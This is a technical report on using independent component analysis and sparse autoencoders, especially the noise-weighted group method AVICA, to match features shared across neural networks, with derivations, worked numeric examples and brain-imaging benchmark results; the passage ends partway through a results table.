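# Noise-weighted independent component analysis and sparse autoencoders for finding features shared by several neural networks

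## The problem of matching features between networks

Feature matching is the task of deciding which internal variables in one neural network correspond to which in another. Two networks trained separately on the same data often perform about equally well, but they may not represent the same properties of their inputs, such as a vertical edge in an image or the fact that a sentence is in French. If they do, researchers can apply what they learn about one network to the next instead of starting again with every new model.

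Independent component analysis (ICA), a method from signal processing, separates mixed recordings into statistically independent signals. Researchers working on brain recordings later extended it to several people at once. One extension estimates a single set of shared signals and treats each person's recording as its own mixture of those signals plus noise. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are networks trained on another network's activations to break them into features, often many thousands. Fitting a separate SAE to each of two networks produces two lists of features that still have to be matched.

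### Activations and their arbitrary axes

An activation is the number that a neuron outputs on a given input. A layer of d neurons turns each input into d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. Running the same thousand inputs through two networks therefore gives two tables of a thousand rows, with one column per neuron. The columns of the two tables need not match, because a neuron's position in its layer depends on its random starting weights. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) point out in *Convergent Learning* that shuffling the units of a layer, along with their outgoing weights, gives an equivalent network.

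In some parts of a network, more than the order of the neurons can change without affecting the computation. The residual stream of a transformer, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, contains no operation that treats individual neurons separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that rotating all its axes together therefore preserves the computation. The axes do matter inside a transformer's MLP blocks, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

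A small example shows how far this can go. Let s₁ and s₂ be two independent signals, each with one value per input, mean zero and variance one. Two networks of two neurons each carry both signals:

- Network A: neuron 1 = 2s₁ + 3s₂, neuron 2 = 2s₁ + s₂
- Network B: neuron 1 = 3s₁ − 2s₂, neuron 2 = s₁ − 2s₂

Neuron 1 in network A and neuron 1 in network B have a correlation of exactly zero, and so do the two neurons numbered 2. Renumbering helps only a little, since pairing each network's neuron 1 with the other's neuron 2 gives correlations of about 0.5 in absolute value. Yet the networks hold the same information. For example, B's neuron 1 equals −1.75 times A's neuron 1 plus 3.25 times A's neuron 2 on every input.

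When s₁ rises by one and s₂ stays fixed, A's activations move by (2, 2) and B's move by (3, 1), so these two directions correspond. A feature here means such a direction in activation space together with the feature's activation, a number for each input. Barez and colleagues define the term more broadly, as any geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. ICA and SAEs both use the narrower definition, although it assumes that features are straight lines, which is not true of all of them.

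### Subspaces, directions and meanings

People who ask whether two networks "learn the same features" may mean any of three things. One is whether the networks span the same subspace, meaning that a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. Networks A and B pass this test, but it is a weak one because any two non-parallel lines in a plane span that plane.

A stricter question is whether two networks share individual features, so that activity along a particular direction in one network rises and falls with activity along a particular direction in the other. Li and colleagues found that neurons in their image classifiers spanned common low-dimensional subspaces, but the specific basis vectors within those subspaces differed. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) formalizes this comparison. Any match between groups of neurons in two networks decomposes into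 "simple" matches that can't be broken down further. Many one-to-one simple matches would indicate very similar representations. If every simple match involves a large group, the networks share a subspace, but their individual neurons don't correspond.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared automatically written explanations for pairs of features and found that closely matched features tend to have similar explanations. In a pair with a similarity of 0.97, both explanations described adverbs of frequency, such as "often". In a pair with a similarity of 0.10, one described abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and the other described characters embedded in longer words. This contrast is partly due to selection, since Paulo and Belrose picked low-similarity examples in which one feature had a good explanation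 and the other had a poor one.

An explanation of this kind describes what a feature responds to, but not how it affects the network's output. To test that effect, Barez and colleagues list causal checks: whether removing the feature removes the concept from the output, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether the effect stays confined to that concept. Two features could correlate well over a set of test inputs and still differ on all of these checks.

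### Independent component analysis of a single network

ICA addresses the question of individual directions, under assumptions. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce it with two microphones in a room where two people are talking at once. The model is

x = As

where x is the vector of measurements, s is the vector of sources (the unobserved signals), and A is the mixing matrix that combines them. The inverse of A is the unmixing matrix W, and s = Wx. Only x is known. For network A above, the mixing matrix has rows (2, 3) and (2, 1), which is also the matrix of Hyvärinen and Oja's worked example. They draw each source uniformly between −√3 and √3, so that the pairs (s₁, s₂) fill a square. The mixed data fill a parallelogram whose edges run along (2, 2) and (3, 1), exactly the directions one would like to recover.

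The procedure first centers the data by subtracting the mean of each measurement. It then applies whitening, a linear transformation that gives the measurements unit variance and removes the correlations between them. The two neurons of network A have variances of 13 and 5 and a covariance of 7. Whitening changes the variances to 1 and the covariance to 0, which turns the parallelogram back into a square, but a tilted one. The remaining mixing matrix is orthogonal, so in two dimensions it has one unknown angle instead of four unknown entries. In d dimensions it has d(d − 1)/2 unknowns instead of d², a little under half as many.

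Hyvärinen (2013) stresses in *Independent component analysis* that correlations cannot determine the missing rotation, because white data stay white under any rotation. The shape of the distribution can be used instead, because by the central limit theorem a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than its parts. The least Gaussian directions are therefore good candidates for the sources.

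One measure of this is excess kurtosis, which for a variable y with mean zero and variance one is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian, positive for a heavy-tailed distribution and −1.2 for a uniform distribution. Suppose y = z₁s₁ + z₂s₂, with z₁² + z₂² = 1 to keep the variance at one. The excess kurtosis of y is then z₁⁴ times that of s₁ plus z₂⁴ times that of s₂. In the worked example, it is −1.2 when y is one of the sources and −0.6 halfway between them. Rotating the axes until the excess kurtosis is as far from zero as possible recovers both sources.

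With Gaussian sources, every angle scores zero, and no other measure could identify the right one. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) explains that any rotation of a vector of independent standard Gaussians has the same distribution as the original, so the data contain no information about the angle. A single Gaussian source among several is not a problem. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) treats the need for non-Gaussian sources as the real difference between ICA and the older method of factor analysis, whose factors are also independent. Kurtosis is a convenient measure, but the theory only needs the sources to be non-Gaussian. Outliers can distort kurtosis badly, so practical algorithms often use more robust measures.

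Hyvärinen lists three conditions for the standard guarantee: the sources are independent, they are non-Gaussian, and the mixing matrix A is square and invertible. The data x then determine the sources except for their order, sign and scale. Doubling a source and halving its column in A leaves x unchanged, as does flipping the sign of both, and the terms of a sum can come in any order. Setting every source's variance to one fixes the scale by convention but not the sign.

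So ICA on network A might return (s₂, −s₁), and ICA on network B might return (s₁, s₂). These signals still need matching, but this is easy because each pair across the two networks correlates at 1, −1 or 0. In real data the correlations are less clear-cut, which makes matching harder. Most ICA algorithms also start from a random point and can stop at a poor solution, so the components need matching even between two runs on the same data set. Group ICA methods, such as the one in *Modeling Shared Responses in Neuroimaging Studies through MultiView ICA* (Richard, Gresele and colleagues, 2020), avoid this step by estimating the common sources of several data sets in one fit.

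### Sparse autoencoders and overcomplete dictionaries

A square mixing matrix allows only one source per dimension. This is a serious limit if networks represent more features than they have dimensions, a condition called superposition. A d-dimensional space has room for at most d directions at right angles to each other, so under superposition the feature directions overlap somewhat. Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues caution that it remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that such neurons can arise without it.

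SAEs allow for superposition by learning an overcomplete dictionary, one with more entries than dimensions. The TopK version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained on OpenAI's GPT models, works as follows:

- Encoder: z = TopK(E(x − b))
- Decoder: x̂ = Dz + b
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖²

The encoder subtracts an offset b from the activation vector x and multiplies the result by the matrix E, which has one row for each of the dictionary's n units, called latents. TopK keeps the k largest of the n results and sets the rest to zero, giving the vector z. The decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of the k corresponding columns of D, and training adjusts E, D and b to reduce the squared reconstruction error. Each latent counts as a feature because it has a decoder direction (its column of D) and an activation on each input (its entry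 in z). Earlier SAEs encouraged sparsity by penalizing the size of the activations, which also shrank them.

SAEs can have many more latents than standard ICA has components. GPT-2 small has a 768-dimensional residual stream, so standard ICA can extract at most 768 components from it. Gao and colleagues fitted SAEs with 32,768 latents to the same model. For GPT-4, they used up to 16 million latents, about 7% of which never fired.

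The larger dictionary comes with a weaker guarantee. An SAE can reconstruct its inputs well without learning meaningful features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with only one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering the space with directions, yet reveal no structure. Classical theory guarantees that an overcomplete dictionary can be recovered when its directions are close enough to orthogonal, but Barez and colleagues think large language models are unlikely to meet that condition. ICA's guarantee is firmer, but it also fails if the sources depend on each other or outnumber the dimensions.

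### Measuring similarity and assigning pairs

Post-hoc matching fits each network's features separately, then pairs them by similarity. The usual measure for SAEs is the cosine between decoder directions. The alternative is the correlation between two features' activations on the same inputs.

Comparing feature directions by cosine requires a common coordinate system. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same network have one, but separately trained networks do not, and if the networks differ in width, the cosine is undefined. In the toy networks, B's direction for s₁ is (3, 1), which is also A's direction for s₂. B's direction for s₂ is (−2, −2), which lies on A's line for s₁. Matching by absolute cosine therefore pairs the wrong signals, which score 1, while the right pairs score 0.89. Correlating the signals' activations gives 1 for the right pairs and 0 for the wrong ones.

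Correlation avoids these problems, but it requires running both networks on the same inputs, and the result depends on those inputs. Where both measures apply, they give related but not identical answers. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares SAEs with different seeds on the image model CLIP, matching latents once by decoder direction and once by how strongly they fire across 50,000 images. For a standard ReLU SAE, switching to the second matching lowered the mean decoder cosine from 0.525 to 0.496 but left the mean activation correlation at about 0.42. *PhysSAE* (2026), on SAEs for networks that solve physics equations, reports both measures because directions and activations can behave differently. It also reports the score for two random dictionaries of the same size. This baseline is useful because, with thousands of candidates, even random directions can be matched to somewhat similar ones.

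The matches also depend on the assignment rule. Best-match assignment gives each feature its most similar counterpart and allows several features to share one. One-to-one assignment uses each counterpart once and maximizes the total similarity, usually with the Hungarian algorithm. Li and colleagues found that the two rules agreed for most neurons in the first layer of their networks, particularly the well-matched ones. Where the rules disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. They suggested that one network might use six filters to span a subspace of faces where another uses five, so one-to-one assignment pairs the sixth filter with an almost unrelated one.

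The choice seems to matter less for SAEs. Paulo and Belrose prefer one-to-one matching on principle but found essentially the same fraction of shared latents with either rule. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses best matches and reports that the Hungarian algorithm gave nearly the same set of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1. Both results concern SAEs trained on similar activations with dictionaries of comparable size. The problem of the sixth filter could recur if two networks divide a concept into different numbers of features.

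### Network seeds and SAE seeds

A seed is the random number that fixes a model's initial weights and sometimes the order of its training data. Reports of features that "replicate across seeds" can refer to two different experiments. In one, the network's seed varies. Li and colleagues did this by training four image classifiers of the same design on the same data from different starting weights. The four reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues compared the networks' neurons directly, without an SAE. The best-matched first-layer neurons correlated at close to 1 and the worst at about 0.3, so some features seem to be learned every time and others only sometimes.

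Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs of 32,768 latents on the same layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using different seeds but the same data in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents met this criterion. Both SAEs were trained on the same network, so the disagreement came entirely from the SAEs.

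When an experiment fits a separate SAE to each of two separately trained networks, a poor match could come from differences between the networks or between the SAEs. The natural control is to fit a second SAE to the first network with a new SAE seed, which shows how much agreement to expect when the network stays the same. Using the same seed for every SAE may inflate the agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, and they suspect that earlier success in matching those SAEs across adjacent layers depended on it.

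## How noise-weighted ICA combines several views

Group ICA estimates one set of independent sources from several views. A view is a table of measurements, such as one person's brain recording or one network's activations. All the views cover the same samples, so row 500 of every table belongs to the same moment or input. Given m views of k columns each, group ICA estimates k shared sources, each with one value per row, and each source's direction in each view.

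Richard, Ablin and colleagues introduced the noise-weighted method, AVICA, in *Adaptive Multi-View ICA* (2021). It fits a probability model with a separate noise level for each source in each view. AVICA starts from one of the simpler methods that don't use such a model.

### Concatenation, CanICA and PermICA

The most direct approach, ConcatICA, places the m tables side by side. It then uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, to reduce the mk columns to k, and runs ordinary ICA on the result. The four columns of the toy networks A and B carry only two signals, so PCA can reduce them to two columns without losing information, and ICA then finds s₁ and s₂.

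When the views also contain noise or signals of their own, PCA can keep those too, because it keeps whatever has a large variance, whether or not the views share it. If B's activations were ten times larger, their variance would be a hundred times larger, and the reduced table would mostly reflect B, including its noise.

CanICA (canonical ICA) looks for what the views have in common instead of what varies most. Varoquaux, Sadaghiani and colleagues (2009), in *CanICA*, designed it to find patterns over brain locations, which take the place of rows here. It has five steps:

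1. Run PCA on each view, keep the leading components and treat the rest as noise.
2. Whiten the components of each view and place them side by side.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition to the combined table. This generalizes canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds combinations of columns that correlate strongly across data sets.
4. Discard every combination whose correlation across views could plausibly have come from noise alone, using a 5% threshold.
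5. Run ICA on what remains.

Because of the whitening, no single view can contribute more than 1 to a canonical correlation, so a high value requires contributions from many views. Whitening leaves a rotation undetermined, as in ordinary ICA. *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (2026) treats this ambiguity as unavoidable in a nonlinear version of the method too. The ICA step then picks the rotation. CanICA minimizes the total squared residual, counting every view's residual equally, and has no parameter for how noisy a particular view is for a particular source. Varoquaux and colleagues warn that small changes in the data can still lead to different patterns.

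PermICA runs ICA on each view separately, matches the sources across views with the Hungarian algorithm and averages each matched group. Richard and colleagues used a version of it as a baseline for MultiView ICA. Their version starts with one view as the reference, then repeats the matching several times with the average of the aligned sources as the new reference. *Independent vector analysis* (2025) describes a related strategy that clusters the components by similarity.

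This is post-hoc matching, and it has two weaknesses that a joint fit can avoid. PermICA unmixes each view using only that view's data, so a clean view can't help unmix a noisy one. It then gives both the same weight in the final average. *A group model for stable multi-subject ICA on fMRI datasets* (2010) adds that merging procedures have no linear model connecting the individual data sets to the group's components, so they can't describe how individuals vary around those components.

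The three methods are fast, but none of them maximizes the likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the observed data. So they lack the statistical guarantees of maximum likelihood, such as making the most efficient use of a large sample.

### Placing the noise on the sources

MultiView ICA and AVICA share one equation:

xⁱ = Aⁱ(s + nⁱ), for i = 1, …, m

Here xⁱ is one row of view i, written as a vector of k measurements, and s is the vector of k shared sources. The vector nⁱ is the source noise, view i's own deviation from those sources. Each view has its own mixing matrix Aⁱ, which must be square and invertible. The sources are independent of each other. The noise is Gaussian and independent of the sources, and the noise terms for different sources or different views are independent of each other.

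Multiplying xⁱ by the unmixing matrix Wⁱ, the inverse of Aⁱ, gives yⁱ = Wⁱxⁱ = s + nⁱ, so each view provides one noisy measurement of every source.

A more familiar assumption adds the noise at the sensors, after mixing, giving xⁱ = Aⁱs + eⁱ. Unmixing then gives s + Wⁱeⁱ. Each entry of Wⁱeⁱ combines noise from many sensors, so the noise on one source is usually correlated with the noise on another. The likelihood is an average over all possible values of the hidden sources, which splits into k one-dimensional integrals when the noise on each source is independent. With correlated noise, it remains a single k-dimensional integral.

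*Shared Independent Component Analysis for Multi-Subject Neuroimaging* (Richard, Ablin and colleagues, 2021) compares the computation needed with sensor noise and with source noise when each source follows a mixture of two Gaussians. With k sources, the formula for estimating a source has 2ᵏ terms under sensor noise, one for each combination of Gaussians, but only two under source noise. For 768 sources, one per dimension of GPT-2 small's residual stream, the formula would have more than 10²³¹ terms under sensor noise and still only two per source under source noise.

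Source noise is equivalent to sensor noise with covariance matrix AⁱNⁱ(Aⁱ)ᵀ, where Nⁱ is the diagonal matrix of source-noise variances. This assumption is convenient, but real noise may not have this form. Richard and colleagues tested MultiView ICA on simulated data with ordinary sensor noise, using 50 sensors and 20 sources and reducing each view to 20 dimensions with PCA. The group ICA methods performed about equally well in this test, so much of the benefit may depend on the noise having the assumed form.

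MultiView ICA uses one fixed noise variance for all views and sources, set to 1 in its experiments. It can still reduce the influence of a noisy view by shrinking that view's unmixed signals, but the scale that brings the noise variance to 1 is generally not the scale that gives the source its correct variance. AVICA avoids this conflict by estimating a separate noise variance vⱼⁱ for source j in view i.

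In the AVICA paper, Richard and colleagues isolated this difference with a small simulation of two one-dimensional views of a single source. The noise variance was 100 in one view and ranged from 0.01 to 100 in the other. AVICA gave the cleaner view more weight and estimated the source well, while the comparison methods could not take advantage of the cleaner view.

*Multi-View Causal Discovery without Non-Gaussianity* (2025) later used the same noise model to estimate cause-and-effect relations, with noise variances and source scales that differ between views.

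### From the model to a likelihood

The likelihood measures how well a proposed set of unmixing matrices and noise variances explains the data. Calculating it starts with a single view. Write G(u; v) for the density at u of a Gaussian with mean zero and variance v. If the sources were known, the density of view i's measurements would be

p(xⁱ | s) = |det Wⁱ| × Πⱼ G(yⱼⁱ − sⱼ; vⱼⁱ)

The product runs over the k sources, and each factor is large when the reading is close to the source. The determinant corrects for how unmixing changes volume. Because the noise is independent between views, the joint density of all views given s is the product of these expressions over i.

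The sources are not known, so the next step multiplies by their density p(s) and integrates over s. Both the noise and the sources are independent across j, so each source has its own integral. Dropping the index j, the part of this integral that involves the readings is

∫ exp(−½ Σᵢ (yⁱ − s)²/vⁱ) δ(s) ds

where δ is the density of a single source. To simplify the sum in the exponent, define

- V = 1 / Σᵢ (1/vⁱ), the pooled noise variance
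- wⁱ = V/vⁱ, the noise weight of view i
- s̃ = Σᵢ wⁱyⁱ, the weighted average of the readings

The weights sum to one, and a view with half the noise variance gets twice the weight. Now write yⁱ − s as (yⁱ − s̃) + (s̃ − s) and expand the square. The cross term is proportional to Σᵢ (yⁱ − s̃)/vⁱ, which is zero by the definition of s̃. This leaves

Σᵢ (yⁱ − s)²/vⁱ = Σᵢ (yⁱ − s̃)²/vⁱ + (s̃ − s)²/V

The sum on the right measures how much the views disagree. It doesn't contain s, so we can move it outside the integral. The remaining integrand depends on the data only through s̃, so the m readings of a source affect its estimate only through their weighted average.

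Taking minus the logarithm and restoring the index j gives the quantity that AVICA minimizes, averaged over rows and up to a constant:

L = Σᵢ [ −log |det Wⁱ| + ½ Σⱼ log vⱼⁱ + ½ Σⱼ (yⱼⁱ − s̃ⱼ)²/vⱼⁱ ] + Σⱼ f(s̃ⱼ)

with f(s̃ⱼ) = −log ∫ exp(−(s̃ⱼ − s)²/(2Vⱼ)) δ(s) ds

The squared term penalizes disagreement between the views. Setting every unmixing matrix to zero would remove this penalty by making all the readings equal, but the determinant term prevents that by going to infinity as a matrix approaches zero. Assuming very large noise would also shrink the disagreement penalty, so the log vⱼⁱ term penalizes large noise. The last term, f, compares the weighted average with the assumed distribution of a source, blurred with Gaussian noise of variance Vⱼ. With a single view there is no disagreement, and the expression reduces to the likelihood of ordinary ICA with this blurred density.

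The papers use different symbols from this report. AVICA writes the noise variance as σⱼ²/(m(λⱼⁱ)²), so (λⱼⁱ)² is the noise weight and σⱼ²/m is the pooled variance. The MultiView ICA paper omits the minus sign in f. *MVICAD2* (2025) repeats the derivation with the correct sign and extends MultiView ICA to sources that arrive at different times or unfold at different speeds across views.

### What the data can determine

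A model is identifiable if no other parameters produce the same distribution of data, apart from harmless changes. In AVICA, as in ordinary ICA, these are changes to the order, sign and scale of the sources, but the same change must apply to every view. For example, if source 3 represents French text in one network, it represents French text in all of them, with the same sign.

The proof shows why no separate step is needed to match sources across views. Within one view, the entries of s + nⁱ are independent and non-Gaussian, so ordinary ICA theory determines them up to order, sign and scale, but each view could still have its own order. Subtracting one view's entries from another's cancels s and leaves only Gaussian noise. If an alternative solution ordered or scaled the sources differently in the two views, some non-Gaussian source would remain after the subtraction, which contradicts the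 difference being Gaussian.

Separating the sources from the noise requires at least two views. Because the noise is independent across views, the covariance between two views' readings of a source equals the variance of that source. The remaining variance in each view is noise.

The guarantee also depends on the mixing matrices being square. When the views differ in size, or when fewer sources are wanted, a separate method must first reduce every view to k dimensions. AVICA's experiments mostly use PCA on each view, and Richard and colleagues acknowledge that this choice affects the results. If a source has little variance in one network, PCA could remove it from that network's view before the fit begins. As with ordinary ICA, square matrices also rule out superposition.

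The remaining condition is that the sources be non-Gaussian, as in ordinary ICA, but having several views can relax it. Rotating two sources together in every view leaves the disagreement penalty unchanged if both have the same noise variance. If their noise variances differ, the rotation mixes less noisy readings with noisier ones, and the penalty changes. Differences in noise can therefore determine the axes even when the sources are Gaussian.

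Richard and colleagues prove a theorem based on this observation for Shared ICA, which has the same model as AVICA. With three or more views, the theorem allows any number of Gaussian sources, provided no two of these sources have the same noise variance in every view. Their theorem for two views has stricter conditions and does not determine the scale of the sources.

Another simulation used five views of four sources. Two sources were Gaussian and differed in their noise, and two were non-Gaussian with equal noise. The maximum-likelihood version of Shared ICA separated all four. CanICA failed completely, and MultiView ICA gave poor results for some random seeds. When all four sources were non-Gaussian and had equal noise, all three methods separated them. Learning the noise variances seems to matter most when some sources are close to Gaussian.

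### The assumed distribution of a source

Calculating f exactly requires a particular source density. AVICA uses a mixture of two Gaussians with mean zero, one with variance 0.5 and the other with variance 1.5. Equation 3 of the paper prints it as

½ [ G(s; 0.5) + ½ G(s; 1.5) ]

The area under this curve is 0.75, but the area under a probability density must be 1. The second ½ is a misprint. AVICA's later formulas weight the two Gaussians equally, and the Shared ICA paper prints the density without the extra factor:

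δ(s) = ½ G(s; 0.5) + ½ G(s; 1.5)

The corrected density has variance 1, as the model requires, and an excess kurtosis of 0.75, so its tails are a little heavier than a Gaussian's.

Real sources don't have to follow this curve. In AVICA's simulations, the sources came from a Laplace distribution (excess kurtosis of 3), and AVICA still reconstructed them better than ConcatICA, PermICA, CanICA or MultiView ICA. According to a proposition in the paper, the true unmixing matrices, up to scale, remain a local minimum of L whatever the true source density is.

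The proof supports a weaker conclusion because it varies only the scales and the noise levels. It doesn't rule out that mixing two sources slightly could lower L. The MultiView ICA paper finds that stability under such mixing depends on numerical conditions involving f and the source distribution. A heavy-tailed prior is a reasonable choice for heavy-tailed sources, but the proposition doesn't show that it is safe for all other sources.

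### One source in three views

Suppose three views with noise variances of 0.5, 1 and 4 share one source. After unmixing, their readings on one input are 2.2, 1.9 and 0.8.

| View | Noise variance | 1 / variance | Weight | Reading | Disagreement penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.615 | 2.2 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.308 | 1.9 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.077 | 0.8 | 0.180 |

The inverse variances sum to 3.25, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. The weighted average is (2 × 2.2 + 1 × 1.9 + 0.25 × 0.8)/3.25 = 2, compared with a plain average of 1.63. View 3 is 1.2 away from the weighted average, which adds 0.18 to L. The same distance in view 1 would have added 1.44, eight times as much.

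The weighted average has an error variance of 1/3.25, or about 0.308. The plain average has an error variance of (0.5 + 1 + 4)/9, or about 0.611, which is worse than using view 1 alone. Adding a noisy view to a plain average can therefore increase the error variance. With the correct weights, adding a view always reduces it, though here view 3 only lowers it from 0.333 to 0.308.

The weighted average is not AVICA's final estimate. A reading of 2 is fairly unusual for a source with variance 1, so part of it is probably noise. AVICA reports the average value of the source given the data, which minimizes the expected squared error. Each Gaussian in the prior implies its own amount of shrinkage:

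- If the source came from the Gaussian with variance 0.5, the best estimate would be 2 × 0.5/(0.5 + 0.308) = 1.24.
- If it came from the Gaussian with variance 1.5, the best estimate would be 2 × 1.5/(1.5 + 0.308) = 1.66.

The two Gaussians are equally likely beforehand, but a reading of 2 is easier to explain with the wider one. Comparing the densities G(2; 0.808) and G(2; 1.808) gives probabilities of 0.275 and 0.725. The final estimate is 0.275 × 1.24 + 0.725 × 1.66, or about 1.54. (The main text of the AVICA paper puts a square root around the variances in this comparison, while its appendix does not. The appendix is right, and the square root would change the answer to 1.50.)

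The shrinkage is nonlinear because the two probabilities depend on the reading. A weighted reading of 0.5 shrinks by 29%, to 0.35. A reading of 4 almost certainly belongs to the wider Gaussian, so it shrinks by only 17%, to 3.31. Shrinkage lowers the expected squared error over all inputs from 0.308 to 0.235 or less.

### Fitting the model

L has no closed-form minimizer and can have several local minima, so AVICA starts from the ConcatICA solution and improves it step by step. Richard and colleagues provide two ways to do this.

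One is a quasi-Newton method, which uses an estimate of the function's curvature to choose each step. It updates the unmixing matrices one view at a time, then the noise weights and overall noise level of each source, and repeats. The exact curvature for one unmixing matrix has about k³ nonzero entries, so using it takes a lot of computation. The method approximates it by treating the unmixed signals as independent, which leaves k(2k − 1) nonzero entries in small blocks that are easy to invert. For 100 sources, that is 19,900 entries instead of about a million. The approximation improves as the unmixed signals get closer to independent. If a step doesn't reduce L, the algorithm halves it until it does.

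The fit also keeps every noise weight at or above 0.001. Without this floor, it could converge to a solution that treats one view as noiseless and ignores the others.

The other method is expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating the hidden sources and updating the parameters. The expectation step calculates the mean and variance of each source on each input, given the current parameters. The maximization step sets the noise variance of each view to the average squared difference between its reading and the source's mean, plus the source's remaining variance. There is no formula like this for the unmixing matrices, so EM updates them with a quasi-Newton step as well.

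EM and the direct quasi-Newton method maximize the same likelihood. EM was slightly faster on simulated data with ten views, five sources and 1,000 rows. But Richard and colleagues preferred the quasi-Newton method for their experiments because its gradients shrink more evenly, which makes convergence easier to detect.

The papers' EM formula for the variance of a source needs correcting before it is implemented. It averages the variances of the two Gaussian cases but leaves out the distance between their means, so in the three-view example it gives 0.237 instead of 0.273. EM adds this variance to its noise estimates, so the omission would make it slightly underestimate the noise in the views.

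### Noise in a deterministic network

To apply the method to neural networks, a researcher runs the same inputs through each network and records one layer's activations in a table, which serves as that network's view. Each row must correspond to the same input in every table, which for language models means the same token in the same text. After centering each table and reducing it to k dimensions, AVICA returns an unmixing matrix for every network, the shared sources and the noise weights. Column j of Aⁱ is the direction of source j in network i's reduced space, and mapping it back through the dimension reduction gives a direction in the original neuron space. The directions for source j are already matched across networks.

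"Noise" is a misleading name here for the part of a network's response that departs from the shared source. A brain recording contains heartbeats, head movements and sensor errors, and it differs each time the person sees the same picture. A trained network with fixed weights normally produces the same activations whenever it receives the same input, so averaging repeated runs can't remove the "noise". Richard and colleagues interpret the noise in MultiView ICA similarly for brains, describing it as individual variability.

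The weights measure how closely a network agrees with the others, not the quality of its features. For example, suppose that three language models each have a direction for French text, and that in one of them the same direction also responds to Italian. This model differs from the other two on Italian sentences, so AVICA would assign it a higher noise variance and a lower weight for that source, even though its behavior is consistent and may be useful. AVICA could also only approximate the difference, because it isn't Gaussian. If two of the three models responded to Italian, the estimated source would move toward "French or Italian", and the model that responds only to French would probably get the lowest weight.

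The weights alone also don't show whether a source is shared. They always sum to one, so three networks with equal noise variances each get a weight of one third, whether those variances are 0.1 or 50. The variances do contain this information, because a reading with noise variance v has a correlation of 1/√(1 + v) with its source. That correlation is 0.95 when the variance is 0.1, but only 0.14 when it is 50.

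In the three-view example, these correlations are 0.82, 0.71 and 0.45. The readings of views 1 and 3 have a correlation of only 0.37, although the model assumes that both contain the same source. Post-hoc matching would have to pair them based on that correlation, whereas AVICA estimates their shared source from all three views.

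## Case 1: brain recordings, where the method was developed

Researchers developed AVICA and its relatives for studies in which many people see or hear the same thing. Most of the tests use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) or magnetoencephalography (MEG). fMRI tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, about once every two seconds. MEG measures the brain's magnetic field at the scalp up to a thousand times a second, but has far fewer sensors than fMRI has voxels. The columns of a view are voxels or sensors, and the rows are usually moments in time.

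Nobody knows the true sources in a living brain, so the tests rely on simulations, artificial heads and indirect measures such as prediction.

### Simulated and artificial sources

In the main simulation of the AVICA paper, Richard and colleagues generated ten views of five Laplace sources, with 1,000 rows. They drew the noise weights at random and varied the overall noise. The typical pooled noise variance ranged from about 0.002 to 5.5, while the source variance was 1. AVICA had the best median source reconstruction over 100 random seeds and estimated the noise weights accurately. The simulated data followed AVICA's equation in everything except the source distribution, so the results mainly confirm that the fit works when the noise has the assumed form.

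A plastic head, or phantom, is a harder test because the sensor noise is real. The head contains electrical sources that researchers can switch on and off, so they know the true signal. In the MultiView ICA paper, Richard and colleagues treated eight source positions as eight views and used only two short recordings of each. MultiView ICA had a median error of 0.0045, compared with 0.073 for PermICA and 0.110 for ConcatICA. AVICA also beat the other methods in a similar test with 2 to 20 positions. Both tests scored only the best extracted source, so they don't measure whether the other extracted sources were meaningful.

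### Predicting a left-out view

The main fMRI test asks whether some people's recordings can predict another person's. It uses four data sets, in which people watched an episode of *Sherlock*, listened to *Forrest Gump*, watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark* or watched short clips. Between 11 and 19 people took part in each, and the AVICA paper used 1,976 to 3,900 brain images per person. The test has four steps:

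1. Fit the model to everyone, using 80% of the recording sessions. This gives each person an unmixing matrix and a mixing matrix.
2. In the remaining sessions, estimate the shared sources from 80% of the people.
3. Apply the mixing matrices of the other 20% to these sources to predict their voxels.
4. Calculate R², the share of each voxel's variance that the prediction explains, and average it over selected brain regions.

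Step 1 includes the "left-out" people, so the test shows whether their mixing matrices work on new scenes, but not whether the model transfers to new people.

Prediction on new rows is still a stronger test than agreement among the fitted views. The fit minimizes disagreement, so it creates some of the agreement on the rows it used. As an extreme example, if two tables of 100 rows and 60 columns are filled with random numbers, the columns of each table span 60 dimensions of a 100-dimensional space, so the two subspaces must overlap in at least 20 dimensions. At least 20 independent combinations of columns will then agree perfectly across the tables but predict nothing on new rows. Prediction also requires the shared sources to account for a good part of each view, whereas two views could agree closely on a source that explains only a thousandth of the variance in either.

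AVICA made small but consistent gains on *Sherlock* and *Raiders*, and was competitive with the other methods on the remaining two data sets. The MultiView ICA and Shared ICA papers give exact scores for 20 sources. The table includes the maximum-likelihood version of Shared ICA, ShICA-ML, which fits the same model as AVICA, and the shared response model (SRM), which requires orthogonal mixing matrices and doesn't use ICA.

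| Data set | PermICA | CanICA | SRM | MultiView ICA | ShICA-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forrest Gump* | 0.098 | 0.181 | 0.180 | 0.191 | 0.200 |
| Clips | 0.099 | 0.110 | 0.081 | 0.114 | 0.121 |
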